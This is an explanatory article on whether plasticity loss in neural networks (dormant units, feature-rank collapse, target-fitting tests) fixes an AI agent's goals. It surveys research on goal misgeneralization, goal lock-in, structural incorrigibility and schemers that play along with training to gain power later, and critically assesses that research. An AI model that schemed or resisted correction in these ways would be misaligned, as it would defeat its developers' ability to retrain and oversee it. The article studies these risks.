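# Does plasticity loss in a neural network fix an agent's goals?

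## The claim and the background it needs

Plasticity loss is a decline in a neural network's ability to fit new targets as training continues. Researchers have studied it mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Units in the network stop activating, its internal features collapse into few dimensions, and it fits new targets worse than a freshly initialized network would. AI safety researchers worry about a different kind of rigidity, in which an agent learns the wrong goal and keeps pursuing it however its developers retrain it. Whether inactive units are evidence that an agent's goal has become fixed depends on what "plasticity" and "goal" each refer to, and the two terms come from different literatures.

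### The agent and its network

A reinforcement learning agent acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position of the pieces on a board, and the agent takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible. In that total, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is usually slightly below one, so later rewards count for less. Many agents also learn a value estimate V(s), which is the expected total of discounted rewards from state s onward under the current policy.

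In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy, the value estimate or both. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) follows a common practice and splits such a network in two. The layers through the last hidden one turn the state into a list of numbers, the features. The final layer, the head, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

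An invented example shows why the split matters. Suppose a maze agent has only two features: φ₁, which is high near a red object, and φ₂, which is high near a blue one. Its value estimate is then

V(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s).

With head weights (1, 0), places near the red object get high values, so an agent that moves toward high values goes to the red object. With weights (0, 1) and the same features, it goes to the blue one. Real networks have hundreds of unlabeled features, but damaging the features and changing the head can still have quite different effects on what the agent pursues.

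### Why the targets move, and what plasticity loss is

An image classifier usually learns from a fixed set of labeled pictures. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data: as its policy changes, it reaches states it never saw before, and the inputs to the network shift. The targets shift as well. In temporal-difference learning, a standard method, each step changes the value estimate like this:

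V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state and α is the step size. The target, r + γV(s′), contains the network's own estimate, so each update changes the targets of later updates. This happens even if the environment and the reward rule never change. Klein and colleagues stress that plasticity loss can be severe in such stationary environments too.

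*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) trained an agent on the Atari game Up n Down for 200 million frames and saved the policy every 10 million. For each saved policy, it sampled states and estimated their values from the rewards that followed, which produced a sequence of closely related prediction problems. The paper used this sequence to demonstrate how a network can lose the ability to learn, even though practice on the early problems would normally be expected to speed up learning on the later ones.

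Klein and colleagues define plasticity loss by comparing a previously trained network with a freshly initialized copy. Both train on the same new task with the same optimizer and, where there is one, the same budget. The plasticity loss is the previously trained network's final error minus the fresh network's final error. If those errors are 0.30 and 0.10 (invented numbers), the loss is 0.20. But the previously trained network may still have learned a great deal, for example if its error on the task started at 1.00.

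Plasticity loss can also be temporary. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that, under its definition, a network can enter a region where optimization is slow and later escape from it. In experiments with noisy observations, *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the loss most pronounced very early in training, so an agent may do much of its learning after that point. The same experiments linked plasticity loss to gradual drops in performance, while catastrophic failures came from unstable value updates. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) acknowledges that plasticity loss may not limit performance at all in many small benchmark environments, but predicts that the problem will grow as tasks become more complex.

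### Reward, goal and goal misgeneralization

An agent's reward is a number that the training process assigns. Its goal is what its choices competently and consistently bring about across situations, including ones it was not trained on. Reward shapes the goal but does not determine it, because agents with different goals can earn the same reward during training. If every training maze contains one red cross and nothing else, an agent that heads for red things scores the same as one that heads for crosses. The two behave differently only when color and shape are separated, as in a maze with a red ring and a blue cross.

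Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent comes out of training with an unintended goal. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a policy misgeneralizes this way when its behavior in new situations "competently advances a high-level goal, but not the intended one". If an agent bumps into walls in a new maze, that is a failure of skill rather than goal misgeneralization.

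The paper uses a planning agent to explain why the distinction matters. One learned model predicts the outcome of each action, and another scores the predicted outcomes. If the scoring model is biased, better predictions make matters worse because the agent plans more competently toward the wrong outcome. Most networks have no separate scoring model, so the paper also counts as goals any learned representations that play a similar role.

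In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Steven Byrnes describes a hypothetical brain-like AI that uses separate algorithms to learn about the world and to learn what to want. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda would change its beliefs but not its desires. A programmer could fix its desires by setting their learning rate to zero, while the rest of the system stayed plastic and kept learning about the world. An ordinary deep network has no separate learning rate for desires, and only experiments can show how closely its goal is tied to the rest of what it learns.

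### The inference, step by step

Spelled out, the argument from plasticity loss to a fixed goal has four steps:

1. The network has lost plasticity.
2. So it cannot learn new behavior.
3. So its present behavior persists.
4. So its present goal persists.

The strongest short argument that plasticity loss fixes an agent's goals is that the weights store the goal, so a network whose weights cannot change cannot acquire a new one. Taken literally, this is correct. If training cannot move any weight, and the agent carries nothing else forward, such as a memory or a standing instruction, no amount of training will give it a different goal.

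The difficulty lies in the phrase "cannot change". A network with plasticity loss ends at a higher error than a fresh network on some test task, but its weights may still move a good deal during training on that task. A new goal may also require only a small change in the weights. In the two-feature maze example, swapping two numbers in the head redirects the agent entirely.

Later steps in the argument have gaps too. An agent can fail to learn new behavior for reasons unrelated to plasticity. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* mentions one, the inability to explore. An agent that never reaches the newly rewarded object gets no signal to learn from. An agent that can't acquire new behavior may also lose its old behavior. Further updates can degrade an existing competence without replacing it with anything coherent, and an agent in that condition has no stable goal. Finally,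 behavior that stays the same in familiar mazes may be compatible with several goals, for the same reason that the training reward was.

The table sets out what each step needs and which sections examine it.

| Claim | What it needs | Sections |
|---|---|---|
| The network has lost plasticity | Measurements that track the ability to fit new targets | What the plasticity measurements measure |
| It cannot learn new behavior | A shortfall large enough to block learning, and no other cause | What losing and restoring plasticity does to behavior |
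| Its present behavior persists | Old behavior that survives further updates | What losing and restoring plasticity does to behavior |
| Its present goal persists | Choices in new situations that still serve the old goal after training for another | What it takes to say that a goal is fixed; Changing the goal while the features stay; Language models: changed dispositions, retained skills |
| A persistent goal points back to lost plasticity (the reverse inference) | No other explanation for the persistence | Early goals that persist through later training; Goals that stay fixed in a network that can still learn |
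| All four steps hold together | Conditions that close every gap at once | When plasticity loss does hold a goal in place |

### Who makes the claim

Few sources state the inference explicitly. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) come closest in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, a position paper about agents that can modify their own learning machinery. They want developers to judge such agents by their "teachability", the capacity to keep absorbing correction, including new goals. They treat loss of plasticity as the empirical analogue of losing teachability. They write that it hurts performance in ordinary machine learning, but is also a safety failure in an AI agent because the agent can stay competent while becoming less correctable. They call the end state "structural incorrigibility", in which correction stops working because the agent can no longer learn from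 it, even if it has no motive to resist.

That asserts most of the chain but stops a little short of the last step, since losing the means to correct an agent doesn't guarantee that the agent keeps one particular goal. The supporting experiment is small, and Wang and colleagues present it only as an illustration. They trained a classifier on synthetic data, either up to a fixed budget of optimization or to more than twice that budget. Accuracy hardly differed (0.917 against 0.915). They then gave both versions the same brief corrective training. Accuracy on held-out correction data improved by 0.0050 in the first case and 0.0044 in the second, with reported spreads of 0.0039 and 0.0033. The overtrained classifier therefore still improved by almost nine tenths as much as the other, and the difference is small compared with the spreads. Such a classifier also has no goal in the sense used here.

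In discussing earlier work, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) remark in *An Emergent Mirage* that corrective fine-tuning "may become ineffective" if a model can no longer revise its internal representations. They add that too much plasticity might make alignment unstable. In their experiments, they fine-tuned a language model back and forth between harmful and sound financial advice, and tracked its answers, the size of the training gradients and the movement of small trainable add-ons to the network. They did not test whether the model had lost the ability to fit new targets, so their remark about corrective fine-tuning remains conditional.

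*The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (Amaral and Aschheim, 2025) proposes more broadly that as AI systems advance, their goals, preferences and refusals will become resistant to outside steering. It links this to research on critical learning periods, after which plasticity declines. An early paper in that research, *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017), showed that a temporary input defect early in training can impair a skill, and that the strong connections a network forms early do not appear to change later. Amaral and Aschheim extend this work to goals, which the 2017 paper does not cover.

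Their experiments do not test that step. They fine-tuned four language models toward a "Cautious Scientist" persona and measured how steady the models' refusals stayed under different steering prompts. Resistance to prompts is a weaker property than resistance to training, and the paper offers only an untested prediction about the training needed to reverse a settled refusal. In one model, the steadiness score rose from about 47 to 64 percent within 20 steps of fine-tuning, then drifted back toward its starting level by step 75, which would be unexpected if the refusals had locked in.

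Other researchers only note a resemblance between their findings and plasticity loss. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents on one goal and then another, and found that preferences from the first stage persisted and could inhibit new ones. They describe the findings as "consistent with known plasticity effects", and equally with gradient starvation, in which dominant features suppress the learning of others. Their evidence is the agents' choices between objects, which can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

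Older alignment writing asks how firmly goals persist but doesn't consider plasticity loss. In *Sticky goals* (2022), Evan Hubinger proposed training an agent to build diamond houses in Minecraft, fine-tuning it to collect diamonds while it could not build, and then removing the restriction to see whether it went back to building houses. One commenter was ready to bet 10 to 1 that it would not. Another asked for separate evidence that the training could carry over anything at all, to distinguish "goal-not-sticky from nothing-is-sticky". If a goal does survive retraining, one similarly has to check whether the agent could have learned anything else in that time, because a general failure to learn would also leave the goal in place.

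In this literature, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), by Vivek Hebbar and Hubinger, comes closest to describing a mechanism like plasticity loss. It lists several possible reasons why early training might shape the final model. One is that early features could "kill gradients", which means cutting off the signal used to update other weights. Hebbar and Hubinger remain mostly agnostic about whether training works this way.

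Carlsmith observes in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* (2023) that discussions of scheming often assume something like lock-in. A schemer is a model that plays along with its training in order to gain power later, and it is usually thought to arise early and then lock itself in. It does this by behaving as training rewards, so that training puts little pressure on its goals to change, and a network could do that with its plasticity intact.

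## What the plasticity measurements measure

Researchers use a few measurements to judge whether a network has lost plasticity. The share of dormant units and the feature rank describe the network's internal activity at one moment. In target-fitting tests, researchers train a copy of the network on new targets and record the remaining error. None of these calculations includes the agent's goal, and they are inconsistent measures even of learning ability.

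### Dormant units

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Researchers call a unit dead if this sum is negative for every input the network receives. A dead unit always outputs zero and gets no training signal, so its weights stop changing. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced a looser category, the dormant unit, which also covers units whose outputs are small compared with the rest of their layer.

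To find a unit's score, one runs a sample of states through the network, averages the size of the unit's activation, and divides by the mean of those averages across the layer:

s_i = E|h_i(x)| / [(1/H) Σ_k E|h_k(x)|]

Here h_i(x) is the activation of unit i on input x, E is the average over the sample, and H is the number of units in the layer. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. The calculation uses the network, a sample of states and τ to find the share of dormant units, usually across all layers except the final one. Sokar and colleagues set τ to zero in their first analyses and mostly to 0.1 in later attempts to revive dormant units.

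Suppose a layer has four units with average activations 2.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. Their mean is 1.0, so the scores are 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. With τ at 0.1, only the last unit qualifies, and one unit in four is dormant. (The paper states that the scores in a layer sum to 1. By its formula they average 1, and here they sum to 4.)

The score is relative to the layer, so if every activation shrank to a thousandth of its size, all four scores would stay the same. It also depends on the sample, because a unit that is inactive on these states may respond to others. And a unit can be useless without being dormant. Klein and colleagues give the example of a tanh unit, whose output can't exceed 1. If its output stays near 1 on every input, its activation is high, but it hardly distinguishes one state from another and passes on almost no gradient.

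### Feature rank

Feature rank describes the last hidden layer as a whole. To measure it, one collects the features for many sampled states in a matrix Φ, with a row for each state and a column for each feature. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how strongly the features vary along each independent direction. If a few directions account for nearly all the variation, the network gives similar features to quite different states, which makes it hard for the head to assign them different values.

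Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counted how many directions it takes to reach nearly the whole sum of the singular values:

srank_δ(Φ) = the smallest k for which (σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ

They set δ to 0.01, so the effective rank is the smallest k for which the first k singular values make up at least 99 percent of the total. The formula takes the matrix and δ and returns a whole number no larger than d, the number of features. With singular values 10, 5, 1 and 0.05, the total is 16.05. The first two make up 93.5 percent of it and the first three 99.7 percent, so the effective rank is 3. Klein and colleagues describe the same formula as a share of variance, but variance is proportional to the squares of the singular values. With squared values, the first two directions would make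 up 99.2 percent of the total and the rank would be 2.

In agents that learned Atari games from a fixed dataset, Kumar and colleagues often found only 20 to 100 active directions among 512 features.

Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, instead divide the matrix by the square root of the number of states and count the singular values above a fixed cutoff. The two counts give different results when all the features shrink together. If the four singular values above shrank to a thousandth of their size, the effective rank would remain 3, but with a cutoff of 0.1 the other count would fall from 3 to 0. The meaning of a report that "the rank collapsed" therefore depends on which count was used.

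### Target-fitting tests

Dormancy and rank are indirect evidence about learning. Lyle and colleagues also measured it directly. They loaded a saved copy of an agent's network, took inputs from the agent's stored experience, and used the outputs of a randomly initialized network as targets. After 50,000 training steps they recorded the mean squared error. In symbols,

C = E_f E_x [(g_θ′(x) − f(x))²], where θ′ = O(θ, f)

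The saved weights are θ, the target function is f, and O is the optimizer with its budget of steps. O turns θ into new weights θ′, which give the network g_θ′. The test takes a network, inputs, a family of targets, an optimizer and a budget, and returns an error. Lyle and colleagues call this error "target-fitting capacity", although a higher error means a less capable network. They leave the budget and the targets open and note that different choices give different notions of capacity. In most of the Atari games they tried, agents saved later in training were on average modestly worse at fitting random targets.

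The version in *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* is shorter and harder. It allows 2,000 steps, and the targets are a + sin(10⁵ f(x)), where f is again a random network. Multiplying by 100,000 makes the sine swing so fast that the target is practically random from one state to the next. The constant a equals the network's current average output. Without it, a trained network would start at a disadvantage merely because its outputs had moved away from zero. Plasticity is then

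P(θ) = b − E[final error]

where b is a baseline such as the variance of the targets. The baseline cancels when one compares two copies from the same training run. If b is 1 and the final error rises from 0.2 to 0.5 (invented numbers), plasticity falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

The learning curves in that paper show that such a fall can consist of slower learning. On the test task, the error of networks from later in training fell more slowly and erratically than that of earlier copies, but it did not get stuck at a high level. A network that scores poorly after 2,000 steps could therefore still score well after many more, which matters if the question is whether retraining could ever succeed.

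*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* changes the test again. Each target is the network's own current output plus the sine of a random number, drawn separately for each input. This keeps the starting error about the same throughout training. The score is the fraction of that error which training removes:

P = (error before − error after) / error before

The fraction can even be negative, because updates on one batch of data can undo progress on another.

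Klein and colleagues bring these variants under one formula. It is the subtraction described earlier, in which a fresh network's error is taken from a trained one's, but it also covers the network's history:

loss of plasticity = c_T(O(θ_T′)) − c_T(O(θ_init))

Here c_T is the error on the latest task, T. The weights θ_T′ are the network's weights at the start of that task, after training on all the earlier ones and after any direct intervention, such as resetting some units. The weights θ_init are random. The 2022 test is the special case with a single task, except that it doesn't subtract a fresh network's error. That subtraction matters because an error of 0.3 may be poor on one set of targets and the best any network could do on another.

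### Reversing the head

Suppose a value network rates each action a in state s as

Q(s, a) = w_a · φ(s)

where φ(s) is the list of features and w_a holds the head's weights for that action. The agent picks the action with the highest rating. In some state it rates going left at 3, going right at 1 and waiting at −2, so it goes left. Now reverse the sign of every number in the head. The ratings become −3, −1 and 2, and the agent waits. In every state, it now picks the action that it formerly rated worst.

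The layers before the head are unchanged, so on any fixed sample of states, every hidden unit has the same activation in both agents. The dormant share is therefore the same, as are the feature matrix, its singular values and its rank. The reversed agent will soon reach different states, and measurements on those could differ.

Target-fitting tests don't distinguish the two agents either. If the reversed network is trained toward −f and the original toward f, their errors at every step have the same size and opposite signs, their hidden layers receive the same updates, and their heads stay exact opposites. (If the optimizer carries over running averages of past gradients, those for the head need reversing as well.) A random network is normally as likely to produce −f as f, so the two agents get the same average score.

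The reversal alone does not give the agent a new goal. The original ratings are based on the assumption that the agent will act well after its next move, so an agent that always takes the lowest-rated action may not competently pursue any goal. Swapping the two head weights in the two-feature maze agent is a clearer example, because it changes which object the agent seeks without changing the features, dormancy or rank. Experiments are needed to determine whether training can produce such a swap.

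Agents can also behave alike but differ in plasticity. Lyle and colleagues compare two networks that output zero on every input, one because its head weights are zero and the other because its ReLUs are all stuck at zero. The first can learn new targets far more easily.

The targets in these tests are deliberately arbitrary. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* uses near-random targets to represent an even spread over everything the network might later have to learn. Retraining for a new goal requires one particular change, so a network could do badly on near-random targets and still manage a change as small as the swap in the maze agent's head. The definition by Klein and colleagues leaves the choice of task open, so one could use the new objective itself as the task. That would bring the measurement much closer to the question, but the result would still be a difference between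 two errors. It would not show which object the agent goes to when red and blue are in different places.

### How well the numbers track learning

Evidence links inactive units and low rank to poor learning. Sokar and colleagues trained DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, on Atari games and saw the share of dormant units rise throughout training. The share fell in an image classifier trained on fixed labels, but jumped each time they reshuffled the labels. They then took a DQN network with many dormant units and trained it to copy the outputs of a well-performing agent. Its performance got worse as training went on, whereas a fresh network kept improving. The two networks differed in more than dormancy, so the comparison doesn't show that the dormant units were the cause. Removing units after they went dormant did not affect an agent's performance, which suggests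 that they contributed little to its behavior by then.

Kumar and colleagues studied feature rank in a small grid world where they could compute the correct values exactly. As the rank fell, a new head trained on the learned features fit those values less accurately. Lyle and colleagues looked at Atari games in which a stronger agent, Rainbow, fell short of human scores. The agents with low feature rank reached less than half of the average human score, and those with high rank tended to do better. In one run on a variant of Pong, the agent started to learn only after its collapsed features had recovered. Lyle and colleagues concluded that sufficient rank appears necessary for progress but is not enough, since an agent also has to explore and work out which actions earned the reward.

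*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.51 between the share of dead units and final accuracy in classifiers that learn a sequence of tasks. The share of dead units therefore accounts for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy (0.51² ≈ 0.26). Accuracy was 27 to 33 percent in settings that kept the share below about 8 percent, and 20 percent or lower where the share exceeded 25 percent.

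Researchers doubted early on whether such links were causal. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) examined agents that learn from fixed datasets. It found that other factors could confound the relationship between effective rank and performance, and warned that studying it under simple assumptions "could be highly misleading". Klein and colleagues name the learning rate and the activation function among those factors. They add, however, that a collapse to a very small rank reliably identifies agents that have failed to fit their data.

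*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* tested several proposed explanations. It trained 128 DQN agents on simple image tasks, in which an agent typically earned reward by naming the class of the image it saw. Every 5,000 steps, it paused training to run the target-fitting test on ten random functions. If dead units caused plasticity loss in general, for example, their share should correlate with it in the same direction in every set of tasks. The correlations were weak, and for each quantity the sign changed from one set of tasks to another. For feature rank and the share of dead units, the sign depended on how the environment gave out rewards. For weight size, it depended on whether the images were photographs or handwritten digits.

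This mixed pattern is strong evidence against any one of these quantities being the general cause of plasticity loss. It is weaker evidence that dead units never matter, because a network may lose plasticity in several ways, and a cause that operates in only some networks would produce the same pattern.

Later experiments show clear mismatches between dead units and plasticity loss, in both directions. In *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026), a network trained at a low learning rate lost no plasticity with 48.6 percent of its last hidden layer dead. On a sequence of digit-recognition tasks with rearranged pixels, capping the weights removed the plasticity loss, although 91.3 percent of the first hidden layer was dead by task 500. A different cap cut the dead share of the last hidden layer from 90.0 to 71.3 percent, but more units died in lower layers and the plasticity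 loss remained.

Language models show the opposite mismatch. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared models of different sizes over successive training cycles. The smallest, with 12 million parameters, lost the most plasticity and kept deteriorating after the fifth cycle, but its share of dormant units did not rise after that. In the 53-million-parameter model, dormancy was concentrated in the eighth layer, where more than 95 percent of units were dormant. An average over the whole network would hide this concentration.

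*PRIME* (2026), a study of cooperating drones that provide emergency communications, reports misleading readings of both dormant share and feature rank. In one variant, periodic resets kept the dormant share at about 10 to 18 percent, but the agents' returns dropped abruptly after about 2.5 million steps without any spike in dormancy. The paper attributes the drop to the resets disrupting useful features. A baseline algorithm with 40 to 45 percent of its units dormant had the higher feature rank but no better policies, probably because noisy activations from nearly silent units inflated the rank.

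Whether dormant units accumulate also depends on the training method. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) compared PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy by gradients, with methods that mutate and select whole networks. When the task kept changing, PPO lost plasticity in most environments, and its share of dormant units rose over the task switches. In the evolved networks, the share varied between tasks but did not rise at the switches. Nisioti and colleagues infer that changing the task is not enough to make dormant units accumulate, and that the accumulation may occur only in gradient-based training. Dormancy also matters less in evolved networks, because a random mutation can revive a unit that gradients no longer reach.

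The count of inactive units can also change for reasons that have little to do with task difficulty. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, studied Atari agents whose first layers keep their random starting weights, so only later layers learn. In Pong, between 3 and 6 of the 64 units in the first trained layer stayed alive. Most of a Pong screen is a bright, unchanging background, so the layer's inputs are far from zero relative to how much they vary. A ReLU is then likely to be on for every screen or off for every screen. When Norton subtracted the average screen from each one, the number of live units rose to between 59 and 63, with the same game and the same random first layers.

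In this case the subtraction greatly helped learning. All the agents trained with it reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, and none did without it in 50 million. But in Breakout, a much smaller learning rate for the first trained layer kept more units alive (36 to 46 instead of 9 to 26), and the agents scored lower, though the smaller rate may itself have slowed them. In Norton's earlier experiments, Pong agents reached expert play with only 3 to 8 live units after very long training. Agents with few live units tended to learn slowly in those experiments, but having few live units did not prevent them from learning.

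### Measuring gradients instead

If what matters is whether a unit can still learn, the gradient that reaches it seems a better thing to measure than its output. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, kept the form of the dormancy score and replaced each activation with the size of the loss gradient at that unit:

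G_i = E|∂L/∂h_i| / (the layer's average of the same quantity)

A unit with a score at or below the threshold counts as inactive. Liu and colleagues give three reasons why activations mislead in newer networks. Where several branches merge, the combined output hides what each branch contributes. With activation functions other than ReLU, a value near zero no longer means the unit is off. And normalization layers rescale activations, so their size is less informative about an individual unit. In a modern network trained to make a simulated dog walk, the activation score missed units that received little gradient and picked out many that received a lot.

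In the gradient score, L is the loss on the current task, so a low score shows only that a unit is learning little from present training. A dead ReLU would also learn nothing from other targets on the same inputs, but a unit whose score is low for some other reason might learn a great deal from them. Another gradient measure, the overall size of the gradients, had a correlation of only −0.11 with final accuracy in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, far weaker than that of dead units. However, this measure is a total for the network, whereas Liu and colleagues compare units within a layer.

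*Stagnant Neuron* (2026) proposes another replacement for dormancy, for teams of agents that learn together. Several methods for repairing networks worked better when they repaired "stagnant" units instead of dormant ones. The paper takes this to mean that stagnant units are the better indicator of plasticity loss, though the result more directly shows that they are the better units to repair.

Even a direct test of plasticity does not always correlate with an agent's performance. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* applied its revised test to agents controlling simulated bodies. When a four-legged body had to run, most runs that scored no better than random actions had lost nearly all their plasticity, and runs that kept more of it tended to score higher. With a two-legged walker, an easier task, plasticity had a weak negative correlation with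 the final score. The test measured plasticity in the network that estimates values, while a separate network chose the actions, so a low plasticity result relates less directly to the agent's behavior.

### Is plasticity loss specific to the task?

*Rethinking Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhiqiang He, 2026), subtitled "An incomplete version", challenges the usual reading more sharply. It proposes that a network that has found a good solution for one task may be in a poor position for the next, where small changes to its weights bring no improvement. On this view, the network keeps its general ability to learn but has trouble with tasks that resemble the old one, and a very different task would get it out of that position.

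The first experiment trained PPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, for 20 million steps, with ReLUs in one version and no activation functions in the other. The ReLU agents developed far more dormant units, converged faster and did about as well in the end, so a high dormant share did not prevent fast learning. But a network without activation functions can compute only linear functions, however many layers it has, and its units have no flat region where they can get stuck. The two versions therefore differ in what they can represent as well as in dormancy, so the comparison gives no reason to think that dormancy helps.

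In the second experiment, He reused the trained value networks for an unrelated problem. The running task describes each state with 17 numbers, so the new problem was to predict the output of a made-up formula from 17 random inputs. The formula mixes squares, products, sines and other terms. He compared the ReLU network with many dormant units, the network without activation functions, and a randomly initialized network. All three learned about equally fast and ended with similar errors at both learning rates tried.

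This looks like the reverse of what Sokar and colleagues found when a network with many dormant units failed to copy a better agent. Task similarity could explain the difference, because their target was closely related to the network's earlier task and the 17-input formula was not. The target-fitting tests weaken that explanation, because trained networks also became worse at fitting near-random sine targets, which are unrelated to the values of game states.

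Another possible explanation is that the inputs differed. Target-fitting tests use states from the agent's own experience, while the 17-input problem used random numbers. A unit that is dormant on every state of a running cheetah may respond to random inputs, so the network could have had many dormant units on its old task and few on the new one. Testing both old and new inputs, each with related and unrelated targets, would distinguish between the two explanations.

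He's paper also offers a proof that a completely dormant unit is equivalent to one with zero gradient. The proof uses the gradient of a unit's output with respect to its inputs, but training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. The proof also assumes a smooth activation function, but a ReLU has a corner at zero. In the experiments, the shares of dormant and zero-gradient units agreed closely in the last hidden layers but less well in the first layer of the value network, where some zero-gradient units recovered.

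Retraining an agent for a new goal would usually keep the observations and change the rewarded outcome. A maze agent would see the same walls and objects but have to learn to prefer blue to red. This retraining is much closer to copying a better player of the same game than to fitting a formula on random numbers. If plasticity loss depends on the task, an agent's success on an unrelated problem would be weak evidence of whether retraining for a new goal would work.

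## What it takes to say that a goal is fixed

Suppose a maze agent learns to go to red objects, is then trained with rewards for going to blue ones, and still goes to red. Its goal has survived only if going to red was originally a goal, rather than a routine or a by-product of some other goal, and the agent still has that goal. Researchers disagree about how to establish even the first condition.

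### Goals as explanations of behavior

According to a view that goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we are justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses his example of a falling stone. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, and Newton's laws predict the path more easily. But a mechanical description of the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

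Orseau and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation. An observer watches something move through a small grid and compares two hypotheses. A "device" chooses each move by a rule that depends only on what is directly in front of it and on its last move. An "agent" heads for one of four colored balloons and sometimes makes mistakes. Each hypothesis is a weighted mixture of many particular devices or agents. If the two start out equally likely, then

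P(agent | path) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the observed moves under the mixture of agents and M_d is their probability under the mixture of devices.

For a path straight to a balloon, the odds favored an agent over a device by about 940 to 1. They favored an agent even more strongly for a path that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because simple reactions explained that path so poorly. The test classified both running in circles and following walls as the behavior of devices. However, it considered only the four balloons as possible goals, so it never evaluated "stay near the walls" as a goal that could explain the behavior. The result therefore depends on which goals the observer includes.

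Whether an observer attributes a goal to a system also depends on whether the observer allows goals to change. One path changed its target partway. Agents in the mixture explained this path far better than devices did when they could switch goals, but worse when each had to keep a single goal. An observer who assumes that goals never change may therefore conclude that an agent with a changing goal has none, so a test for lock-in can't make that assumption.

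MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a proposed goal predicts behavior compared with random guessing. For a single decision among n actions, their score is

MEG = max_β E[log π_β(a) − log(1/n)]

Here π_β is a model of an agent that pursues the goal with competence β, and a is the action actually taken. β can be negative, and the calculation uses the value that best predicts the action.

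In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best model gives that move an 80 percent probability. Under that model, the average log probability of the mouse's moves is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

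A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its moves are just as predictable from where the cheese is. If retraining turned a cheese-seeking mouse into a cheese-avoiding one, this score would not change. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version that would distinguish the two. But a measure of how goal-directed an agent is isn't enough by itself to identify which goal it has.

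MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. The score depends on which outcomes one considers, and if an agent's own actions count as outcomes, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so anything an agent always does would qualify as its goal. The score also describes behavior in one set of circumstances. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. They suggest that true goals might be the ones that keep predicting behavior when circumstances change, but leave this to future work.

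Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. A mouse that goes after a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Each description can be made more specific, and there is no general way to tell which level of detail is right. They conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system.

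This is a serious objection to the idea that an agent has one correct goal. It is a weaker objection to comparisons between stated alternatives, such as whether an agent picks red or blue when it can reach both. But whether a goal counts as locked in still depends on how specifically it is described. If retraining moves an agent from red crosses to red rings, a goal described as "red crosses" has changed, while one described as "red things" has persisted. Researchers therefore need to say before the test which alternatives would count as a change.

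### Goals inside the agent

Other researchers, including Abel and Ho (2026) in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals as representations inside the agent that combine with each other and with knowledge about the world. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that regular stretching prevents it, even though the goal hasn't changed. Abel and Ho suggest that this ability to combine with new knowledge may be the hallmark of goal-directed behavior.

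*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) quotes a similar requirement from Kenton and colleagues, who define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if they knew that their decisions affected the world differently. This condition concerns how a system would respond, so one can test it without finding a goal inside the network.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for looking inside an agent anyway. An agent may be pursuing the goal but fail because it lacks an ability. And an agent with a different goal may behave as its developers want because doing so is useful to it.

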